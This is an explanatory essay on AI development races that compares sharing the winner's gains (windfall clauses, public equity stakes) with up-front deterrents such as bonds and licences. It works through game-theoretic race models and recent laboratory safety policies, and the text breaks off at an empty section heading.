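# Sharing AI gains afterwards or deterring dangerous development beforehand: which restrains a race?

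## What is being compared?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states in which being first to a powerful AI system brings a large advantage and taking care slows a competitor down. The worry is that each competitor will skimp on safety to stay ahead, and researchers have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. After-the-fact (ex-post) sharing transfers part of the winner's gains to others once the gains exist, so that coming second is less bad. An up-front deterrent places a burden or prohibition on a dangerous act before or when a developer commits it, whether or not harm follows. Some familiar instruments, such as liability for accidents, don't fit neatly into either definition.

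### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories are each a few months from a system that could do enormous damage if it went wrong. Each can spend those months on safety tests and obtain a certificate from an independent inspector, or skip the tests and try to deploy first. The first laboratory is assured a share of the winner's profits if it loses. The second has no such assurance, but it had to deposit a large sum with a third party and will lose the money if it deploys without the certificate. The dispute is over which laboratory has the better reason to finish its tests.

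Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses both arrangements in a mathematical model of two rivals deciding when to deploy. In Tan's version of deterrence, an independent custodian holds the developer's money and returns it after a safe deployment. A developer that deploys without certification loses the money even if nothing goes wrong. Tan calls this "private liability", but "bond" is clearer, since ordinary liability applies only after someone gets hurt. The profit share instead narrows the prize gap, the difference between what a competitor gets by winning and what it gets by losing.

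In game theory, a payoff is what an outcome is worth to a competitor, and the expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose two laboratories are racing for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Testing removes the danger, while skipping tests leaves a one-in-five chance of a disaster that wipes out the prize. If both laboratories test or both skip tests, they are equally likely to win. If only one skips tests, it always wins the race. Its expected value is then 80, compared with 50 for each laboratory when both test.

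The table gives one laboratory's expected value under four sets of rules. Only the laboratory that deploys first can pay a share or lose a bond.

| This laboratory / its rival | No remedy | Winner pays 40 to the loser | Winner pays 40 to outsiders | Bond of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests / tests | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Rushes / tests | 80 | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| Tests / rushes | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rushes / rushes | 40 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

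A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. With no remedy, rushing yields more whatever the rival does, so both laboratories rush and each expects 40, although each could expect 50 if both were careful. If the loser receives a payment of 40, testing against a careful rival brings 50 and rushing brings 48, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. The bond also makes mutual care an equilibrium, through a different mechanism. Under both rules, however, rushing still yields more against a rival that is already rushing, so mutual rushing remains an equilibrium. At these sizes the share and the bond make care possible, but each laboratory still has to believe that the other will be careful.

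The table also leaves out harm to the rest of the world. If a disaster would inflict a loss of 1,000 on everyone else, then every decision to rush and win carries an expected loss of 200 that appears in neither laboratory's payoff. Economists call harm to people other than the one who chose the act an externality. Tan's model contains a version of this even though it includes only the two rivals. A disaster hurts both, but each counts only its own loss, while a planner who cared about both would count both losses.

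### The order of events

A race of this kind has five stages: promise, development, deployment, outcome and payment. First, a company makes a pledge or a government makes a rule. Developers then build their systems and decide how much care to take, and one of them deploys. The outcome may be a fortune, a disaster or something less dramatic, and afterwards one party may owe another money. The choices that matter for safety come during development and at deployment, so it seems natural to sort the remedies by whether they come before or after deployment.

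In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the legal scholar Steven Shavell (2003) offers a finer scheme, with three stages at which the law can intervene. It can prevent an act, as when an authority refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. It can punish an act regardless of the result, as when an inspector fines a hotel for having no sprinklers although no fire has broken out. Or it can act only after harm occurs, as accident law does. Sharing the gains from AI requires a fourth stage, after a profit is made, which fits the scheme because Shavell treats a reward as a negative sanction.

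| Instrument | When it takes effect | Trigger | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before training or deployment | A plan to act | Nobody |
| Bond | Deposit before deployment, forfeiture at deployment | An act: deployment without certification | The developer if it complies, otherwise a party that the rules name |
| Fine | After the act | An act: breach of a rule | The state |
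| Threat of retaliation | Warning beforehand, retaliation after the act | An act: a rival's dangerous step | Nobody |
| Liability | After harm | A harm | The victims |
| Windfall clause | After very high profits | A profit | Good causes, potentially worldwide |
| Profit tax | After profits | A profit | The taxing state |
| Public equity stake | Shares early, dividends later | A law or a gift, then a profit | The public, usually of one country |
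| Benefit sharing between countries | After gains | A gain | Other countries, perhaps including the losers |

Licences for AI training barely exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual route to them: companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before each run, much as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments need it now. A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away a set share of its profits above a very high level. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which developed the idea in detail, suggests a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of world output.

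Unlike the other approaches, threats between states need not involve any payment. The obvious model is nuclear deterrence. Tan disputes the common intuition, supported by that example, that a big enough shared catastrophe will hold everyone back. A disaster that would strike both sides equally gives neither a reason to prefer following to leading, whereas a threat of retaliation singles out the side that acted.

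### Timing, trigger and recipient

Arguments about "before" and "after" often mix three questions: when money is paid, what triggers the payment, and who receives it. Liability shows that the date of a payment can mislead about when it affects behavior. Liability is paid after the harm, and usually after a lawsuit. Yet Shavell (2000) argues in *Economic Analysis of Law* that most of its social benefit comes from its effect on accident rates. Compensation is a weak justification, since ordinary insurance compensates victims more cheaply and the legal system appears to spend more than a dollar for every dollar it delivers to them. Liability therefore works mainly before the harm, by giving a developer that expects to pay for damage a reason to avoid causing it.

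The threat of a penalty deters an actor only up to the value of what it owns. Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do will engage in the risky activity too often and take too little care. Shavell's 2003 chapter gives the example of an act that brings a person 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only if the harm occurs deters only someone with at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. The difference is even greater for an extreme AI disaster. Tan observes that nobody would be alive to pay a penalty triggered by human extinction, so the trigger has to be something that happens earlier.

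Conversely, an equity stake is, for the purposes of a race, largely a claim on later gains, even though the shares change hands early. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders expects a 5% annual dividend to give every American more than $1,000 a year at first. OpenAI has proposed its own fund, which would start with donated shares, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports industry estimates of a stake between 1% and 5%. In both cases, most of the shares' value arrives only if the companies go on to prosper.

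Proposals to share AI gains mostly, but not entirely, take effect after the gains are made. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), notes that the Sanders bill would give the government voting rights and seats on company boards. A shareholder with enough votes can object to a deployment before it happens, so this part of the bill is more like a licence than a dividend.

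Who receives the money matters a great deal for sharing but rather little for deterrence. A developer that loses a bond of 40 is 40 poorer whether the money goes to the treasury or to a hospital. With sharing, much of the restraining effect depends on what the loser gets. Tan describes a windfall clause as guaranteeing something to the second mover, but the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose sends the money to good causes, and a losing laboratory has no special claim on it. In the first table, when the winner pays 40 to outsiders, every payoff shrinks by two-fifths, so rushing still beats testing against either kind of rival and the payment does not make developers more careful.

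That is the extreme case, in which the laboratories do not value the outsiders' gain at all. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) covers the cases in between with a measure called donation enmity, which is how bad a competitor thinks it is for the prize to go to the clause's beneficiaries, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At 1, the clause does nothing for safety in their model, as in the table. At lower values, a laboratory that loses still places some value on where the money went, so it has less reason to rush. National taxes look weak by this standard. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it, and a foreign rival that loses the race may value that little.

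### Why expectations matter

A payment after the race can affect the race only if competitors expect it when they choose how careful to be. Tax policy illustrates this. The Institute for Government explains in *Windfall taxes* that a one-off tax on past profits should in theory do little damage to economic activity, because companies cannot go back and change what they did. Britain's 1997 levy on privatised utilities was a tax of this type. The 2022 energy profits levy applied to profits from the day it was announced, so oil and gas companies could adjust to it, and the Institute therefore thought it more likely to distort their behaviour.

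Finance ministers favour taxes that don't change people's behaviour. Baunsgaard (2022), in *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector*, notes with approval that governments can tax excess profits without discouraging investment. Someone who wants to slow a race should want nearly the opposite. A surprise levy on the winner of an AI race could raise a vast sum without restraining anyone, because the winner would have made all its safety decisions before hearing of the levy.

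A promise to share gains restrains the race less if the laboratories doubt it will be kept. In the earlier example, if both laboratories think there is an even chance that the winner will pay the loser its 40, the promise is worth only 20 in expectation. Rushing against a careful rival then brings 64 and testing brings 50, so mutual care is no longer an equilibrium. The laboratories would have reason to doubt the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company with large obligations under the clause would by definition be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might use its money and technology to defeat enforcement. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to persuade because the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it.

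A further difficulty is that any payment would be far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance of owing about $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the obligation costs the company roughly $650 million today, which they present as an advantage because it makes signing cheap. But an obligation that costs so little today is unlikely to change the company's present conduct much. Bova and colleagues reasonably answer that the clause need not affect developers until they think transformative AI is plausible, and that by then the prize and the payment will seem equally large. If so, the clause's effect depends on what developers believe late in the race, when a leader may already be thinking about how to get out of the deal.

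Deterrents also depend on expectations. A fine deters developers only if they expect a regulator to collect it. A bond has the advantage that the developer has already handed over the money, but it requires a credible inspector. Tan accepts that forfeiture cannot work without safety certification that outsiders can observe and audit.

### Fairness is a different reason

Most people who want to share the gains from AI have reasons unrelated to races. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for their clause mainly because AI might destroy jobs and concentrate wealth and political power in a few companies, and Bova and colleagues call it surprising that a proposal with those aims would also promote safety. Sanders argues that the public should own part of AI because it rests on the collective knowledge of humanity. These arguments could be sound even if sharing had no effect on how carefully anyone builds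 AI, so they cannot settle whether sharing or deterrence does more to restrain a race.

The aims of sharing gains fairly and restraining a race can conflict. An equal payment to every person on Earth is appealing as a matter of justice, but it might leave a rival laboratory with as much incentive to win as before. Paying the rival itself would reduce that incentive most directly, but its shareholders hardly have the strongest claim to the money.

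## Why would developers cut safety to get ahead?

Paying the loser weakens the incentive to win because competitors respond to the gap between the rewards for winning and losing, not just to the winner's reward. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) worked this out for promotions inside companies. A vice-president's salary might triple on the day they become president, although their skills do not. The paper explains the president's salary as a prize that makes people work harder while they are still vice-presidents.

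### The prize gap

In their simplest case, two evenly matched contestants compete for a winner's prize W1 and a loser's prize W2. Each chooses an amount of effort x at a cost C(x), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Luck also affects the result. Each contestant then adds effort up to the point where

C′(x) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

The left side is the cost of one more unit of effort. The right side is the prize gap multiplied by g(0), the amount by which one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when the two competitors are level.

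Suppose an extra hour of work a week raises a contestant's chance of winning by one percentage point and costs the contestant 0.02 times the hours already worked. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, an extra hour is worth 1, so both work 50 hours. With prizes of 200 and 100 they still work 50 hours, because the gap between the prizes is the same. With prizes of 80 and 20 they work only 30, although the total prize money is the same as in the first case. The level of the prizes affects only whether anyone enters the contest.

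If an employer sets too wide a gap between the rewards for winning and losing, its staff will leave for a company with a less exhausting contest. In an AI race, nobody sets that gap. The effort is also different, because developers can go faster by skipping safety tests.

### A model of racing to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between safety and speed, and much of the later literature extends its model. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so taking more care slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

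A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, is how bad it thinks a rival's safe success would be, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), so it values that success at 1 − e. If the winner's level of safety is s, the winner can expect s and each loser (1 − e)s. The difference, e × s, is the prize gap in this model. Bova and colleagues point out that any disaster that hurts every team equally fits the model, even one short of human extinction. For example, governments might respond to a disaster by banning the technology, which would hurt every team equally.

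Suppose now that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the safest the leader can afford to be is

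s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can be completely safe. The leader cuts corners to keep the second team from overtaking it, even though the second team never deploys anything.

The overall risk is the average risk across all the leads that might arise. For two teams, with µ at least as large as e, it is e(3µ − e) / 3µ². If µ is 2 and e is 0.5, that is 0.5 × 5.5 / 12, or about 22.9%. The lead is too small for full safety in about 44% of these races, and in those the chance of disaster averages slightly more than half.

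The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a few other cases, all with µ = 2. It also covers races in which teams know only their own capability, or not even that.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.1 | 0% | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
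| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

Higher enmity raises the risk because the second team will gamble more to avoid losing. More teams usually raise it too, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. The average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. More teams don't raise the risk when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

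The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. In the two-team race with enmity of 0.5, a small cut in safety brings an expected gain only half as large as the expected loss, so neither team makes it. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones start to risk cutting safety, though they win only when their rivals are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, any close race is dangerous, however capable the teams are. But in the first row, where the teams hardly mind losing to each other, the race is safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

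These percentages depend heavily on µ, the importance of capability relative to skipping precautions. If µ is 10 instead of 2, the risk in the main example falls from 22.9% to about 5%. Nobody has measured µ for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### Knowing where a rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to the model for two rival states. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

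exp(m k₁) / [exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)].

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the original one. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has about a 65% chance of winning. When the scores are equal, a state's chance of winning rises with its score at a rate of m/4, which plays the same role as g(0) in the tournament formula.

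More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to raise the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. States relax when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In an example with µ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that even close rivals gain little from cutting safety, so the calming effect on distant rivals outweighs the added danger between close ones.

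Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct matters. Safety is then partly a public good, because each state bears all of the slowdown from its own care but gets only part of the protection it would like. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies release powerful systems within months of each other.

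Their historical cases illustrate the mechanism. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States, which had not treated speed as a priority, revived its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. By contrast, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing proof. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. I think these cases are weak tests of the model, because the missile case is mainly about how many weapons each side built rather than how carefully.

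Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people treat a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress and feel sure which approach will work. If so, public rankings of AI laboratories become more dangerous as success seems nearer.

### Why carelessness spreads

The teams in these models calculate their best move. Companies may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this process. Developers meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize. Careful developers move at speed 1, and their precautions slightly reduce their payoff. Careless ones move faster, at speed s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

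In a short race, the final prize is larger than everything earned along the way. If the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with everyday earnings of 4. The table shows a developer's expected gain per round, as a fraction of the prize per round, when s is 1.5. It leaves out everyday earnings and the cost of precautions.

| This developer / its rival | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
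|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful / careful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Careless / careful | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Careful / careless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless / careless | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when p is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. But care spreads through the population only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between those values, carelessness takes over even though everyone would be better off if everyone were careful.

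At p = 0.6, carelessness spreads because a developer does better by being careless against either kind of rival. At p = 0.7, a developer facing a careful rival does best by being careful too. However, a developer equally likely to meet either kind has an expected payoff of 0.25 from care and about 0.34 from carelessness, so carelessness still spreads. The same problem of trust left mutual rushing as an equilibrium in the opening example, even with a bond or a payment to the loser.

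In a long race, where the prize is very distant, everyday earnings matter more than in a short one, and developers who start out careful and then copy their rival's last move can limit carelessness. Rewards and sanctions can also change the outcome.

Han and colleagues conclude that when p is below 0.33, carelessness is better for the group and regulation could do harm. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average gain. The result still holds if a setback also hurts the other racers, but caution would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk if a disaster hurt the rest of the world.

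### Is there really so much to win?

All of these models assume a large gap between winning and losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the gap is as large as governments think. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Advocates of racing expect that the first state to control AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

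Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such dominance probably requires a long lead, which is hard to keep. Rivals can train their own systems on a leader's outputs or steal the model itself, and AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined state. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Rapid self-improvement by AI might turn a small lead into a large one, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system.

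They express the argument as a series of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| This state / its rival | Advocates' view | With greater dangers from a mutual race | With smaller gains from racing alone as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back / holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races / holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back / races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races / races | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. That equilibrium is fragile because a state does better by racing if its rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state can influence what its rival does.

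If leads are hard to keep, losing matters less, which lowers e in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but competitors are also closer together, which lowers Δ. The leader's safety is Δ/e, so halving both leaves it unchanged. A smaller prize makes the race safer only if e falls by a larger proportion than Δ.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because a state that starts racing persuades its rival that it must race too. They think no AGI race between states was under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. This evidence is more persuasive about states than about companies, which can race for customers and investment without expecting to dominate the world.

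### What laboratories have changed because of rivals

Companies' safety policies give some direct evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement. OpenAI did say it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

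Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This included a promise to pause if the company could not put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that arrangement with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributed the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

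Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, as Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day the policy changed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

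Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) contains a rule that looks much like Armstrong and colleagues' result. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic also promises to match or exceed them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

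These documents show that rivalry has changed what laboratories are willing to promise, but they are much weaker evidence that it has changed what laboratories do. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen. A company might also want looser rules to save money or effort, and cite competition because it sounds more respectable in public.

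Anthropic's stated reason is its fear that less careful developers would set the pace and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. It does not mention lost profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laboratory with safety s prefers winning to losing against a rival with safety r whenever s is greater than (1 − e)r, where e is the level of enmity. Even with no enmity, a laboratory wants to win if it believes it is the more careful of the two, and most laboratories probably believe that about themselves. A share of the winner's profits would do little to calm the fear that a less careful rival will win. A rule that held the rival to the same standard would address that fear directly, and Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety case of every leading developer.

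## How could sharing the winner's gains make a race safer?

A company that loses less by coming second has less reason to skip precautions to come first. The windfall clause could have this effect, although its inventors designed it mainly to spread wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues give four public reasons for the clause in a short version of their proposal, and slowing a race is not one of them. O'Keefe came closest to giving that reason in a 2019 talk, when he suggested that work on sharing the benefits could show countries that they would gain more by cooperating than by racing. Bova and colleagues later added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to see how it would affect safety.

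### What a company would promise

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company gives away a percentage of that profit, and the percentage rises in brackets, as in an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration.

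| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit inside the bracket | Average rate at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profit. This average rate is what matters for the race, and it is much lower than the 20% in the table.

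No technology company was near these levels when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. The researchers found no company that had ever reached the third. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% mark.

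Several details make the promise harder to escape. Under the brackets, a company that earns more always keeps more, so it has no reason to hold its profits down. The calculation includes the profits of subsidiaries, which stops a company from moving money to a subsidiary that never signed. Selling the AI system to an outsider doesn't help much either, because the sale price counts as profit. The 1% bracket requires only about what a large American company already gives to charity, but the early payments would give everyone practice, and in a later lawsuit they would be evidence that the company meant to be bound.

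### Why sign before there is any money?

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a promise to share the gains has a present cost of $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Signing would immediately bring benefits such as goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation.

That cost rises quickly as the windfall approaches. If the same company had a 20% chance of owing the same annual sum starting in ten years, the same discounting method would put the cost at about $340 billion, roughly 500 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn that "the clock is ticking", because a company that can already see its windfall coming has much less reason to sign.

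The low initial cost also helps make the promise lawful. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, give them wide discretion over donations as long as the gifts are reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, rather than by the hundreds of billions of dollars the company might eventually give away. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, over fifty times what investors had valued the whole company at earlier that year, but the grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it.

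According to O'Keefe's talk, shareholders had challenged corporate giving in seven court cases and lost them all. None of those cases involved as much money as a triggered windfall clause would. The clause would be a contract with the organisation that distributes the money, so that somebody would have the right to sue if the company refused to pay.

### What the promise does to the prize gap

Bova and colleagues model the clause with two numbers. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures from 0 to 1 how much a company dislikes where the money goes.

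As before, a company values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. With the clause, a winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and gives away τ, which it still values at 1 − d per unit. Safe success is therefore worth

(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd.

The loser values the winner's remaining profits at 1 − e and the donations at 1 − d, so the winner's safe success is worth

(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

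to the loser. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives a gap of (1 − τ)e, where it used to be e. The donations appear in both expressions and cancel out.

What determines safety in the model is the size of this gap relative to the value of winning. Dividing one by the other gives the effective enmity, the level of enmity at which a race without the clause would be equally dangerous:

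effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The leader's safety then equals its lead, Δ, divided by effective enmity instead of e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can be more careful because the second company is less willing to take risks to overtake it.

In the earlier example, two companies had a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5. Suppose the winner must now give away half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2. A company then values its own safe win at 0.90 instead of 1, and its rival's safe win at 0.65 instead of 0.50. The gap between these values halves to 0.25, and effective enmity is 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 raises its safety from 0.20 to 0.36. The share of races too close for full safety falls from about 44% to 26%.

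Putting 0.28 into Armstrong and colleagues' formula for overall risk gives

0.278 × (6 − 0.278) / 12 = 0.132.

The clause therefore cuts the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 13.2%. Before the race each company has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is the average of 0.90 and 0.65, multiplied by the 86.8% chance of a safe result. This gives 0.672, up from 0.578 without the clause. About four-fifths of the improvement comes from the lower risk of disaster. The rest arises because a company loses less on average by donating half the prize than it does when a rival keeps all of it.

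The formulas come from Bova and colleagues, but these figures and those in the table below are new calculations. Each cell shows the risk of disaster, then each company's expected payoff.

| Pledged share | Donation enmity 0.2 | Donation enmity 0.4 | Donation enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9%, 0.578 | 22.9%, 0.578 | 22.9%, 0.578 |
| 25% | 18.4%, 0.622 | 19.4%, 0.574 | 20.4%, 0.527 |
| 50% | 13.2%, 0.672 | 14.8%, 0.575 | 16.8%, 0.478 |
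| 75% | 7.2%, 0.731 | 8.7%, 0.582 | 10.9%, 0.434 |
| 100% | 0%, 0.800 | 0%, 0.600 | 0%, 0.400 |

Every pledge in the table makes the race safer, but companies don't always gain. At a donation enmity of 0.6, they dislike the beneficiaries so much that the extra safety isn't worth the money. In the middle column, giving away half the prize leaves the companies very slightly worse off than having no clause, but giving away all of it leaves them better off. A total pledge removes the prize gap, so nobody cuts safety.

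The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues propose are much too low to produce these results. Their $5 trillion company would give away 9.8% of its profit, which at a donation enmity of 0.2 lowers the risk only from 22.9% to 21.2%. A company whose profits equalled a tenth of gross world product would give away about 18%, and the risk would still be 19.7%. No company could reach the 50% pledge in the example, because the top rate is 50% and applies only to part of the profit. The proposed rates may be sensible for spreading wealth without discouraging companies from signing, but restraining a race would take far higher ones. Bova and colleagues suggest that companies might accept even a 100% pledge while the windfall looks remote.

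### Does another model agree?

These figures depend on a simple model in which the company with the highest score always wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models a race in which arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Three laboratories are passing through the dangerous period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If they survive, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a prize.

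Gan chooses the starting numbers so that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. At first, the prize makes up half the total value at stake. When Gan reduces that share to a quarter and changes nothing else, the laboratories use 8.4% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%.

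Gan does not model a windfall clause, but his definitions show what such a cut would require. The winner could divide half the prize equally among the three laboratories, itself included. Or it could give two-thirds of the prize to outsiders, which would work even if the laboratories cared nothing for them. In Bova and colleagues' model, a clause of that kind would have no effect.

The models' results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the loser. In Gan's model, losing laboratories keep businesses that the clause doesn't affect, so a smaller prize matters less compared with what they have anyway. In Bova and colleagues' model, everything a loser values comes from the winner's success, so when the winner has less to keep, the loser's payoff shrinks in proportion. The first assumption fits a market in which several AI companies survive, and the second fits one in which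 the winner takes nearly everything.

If the prize disappeared, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would still be 12%, because each laboratory would count only its own third of the danger it adds. Gan's starting figures are illustrative, and the prize matters less when the danger is lower. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and a pace that suits all three laboratories, compared with 91% at the higher figure.

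### When would companies join?

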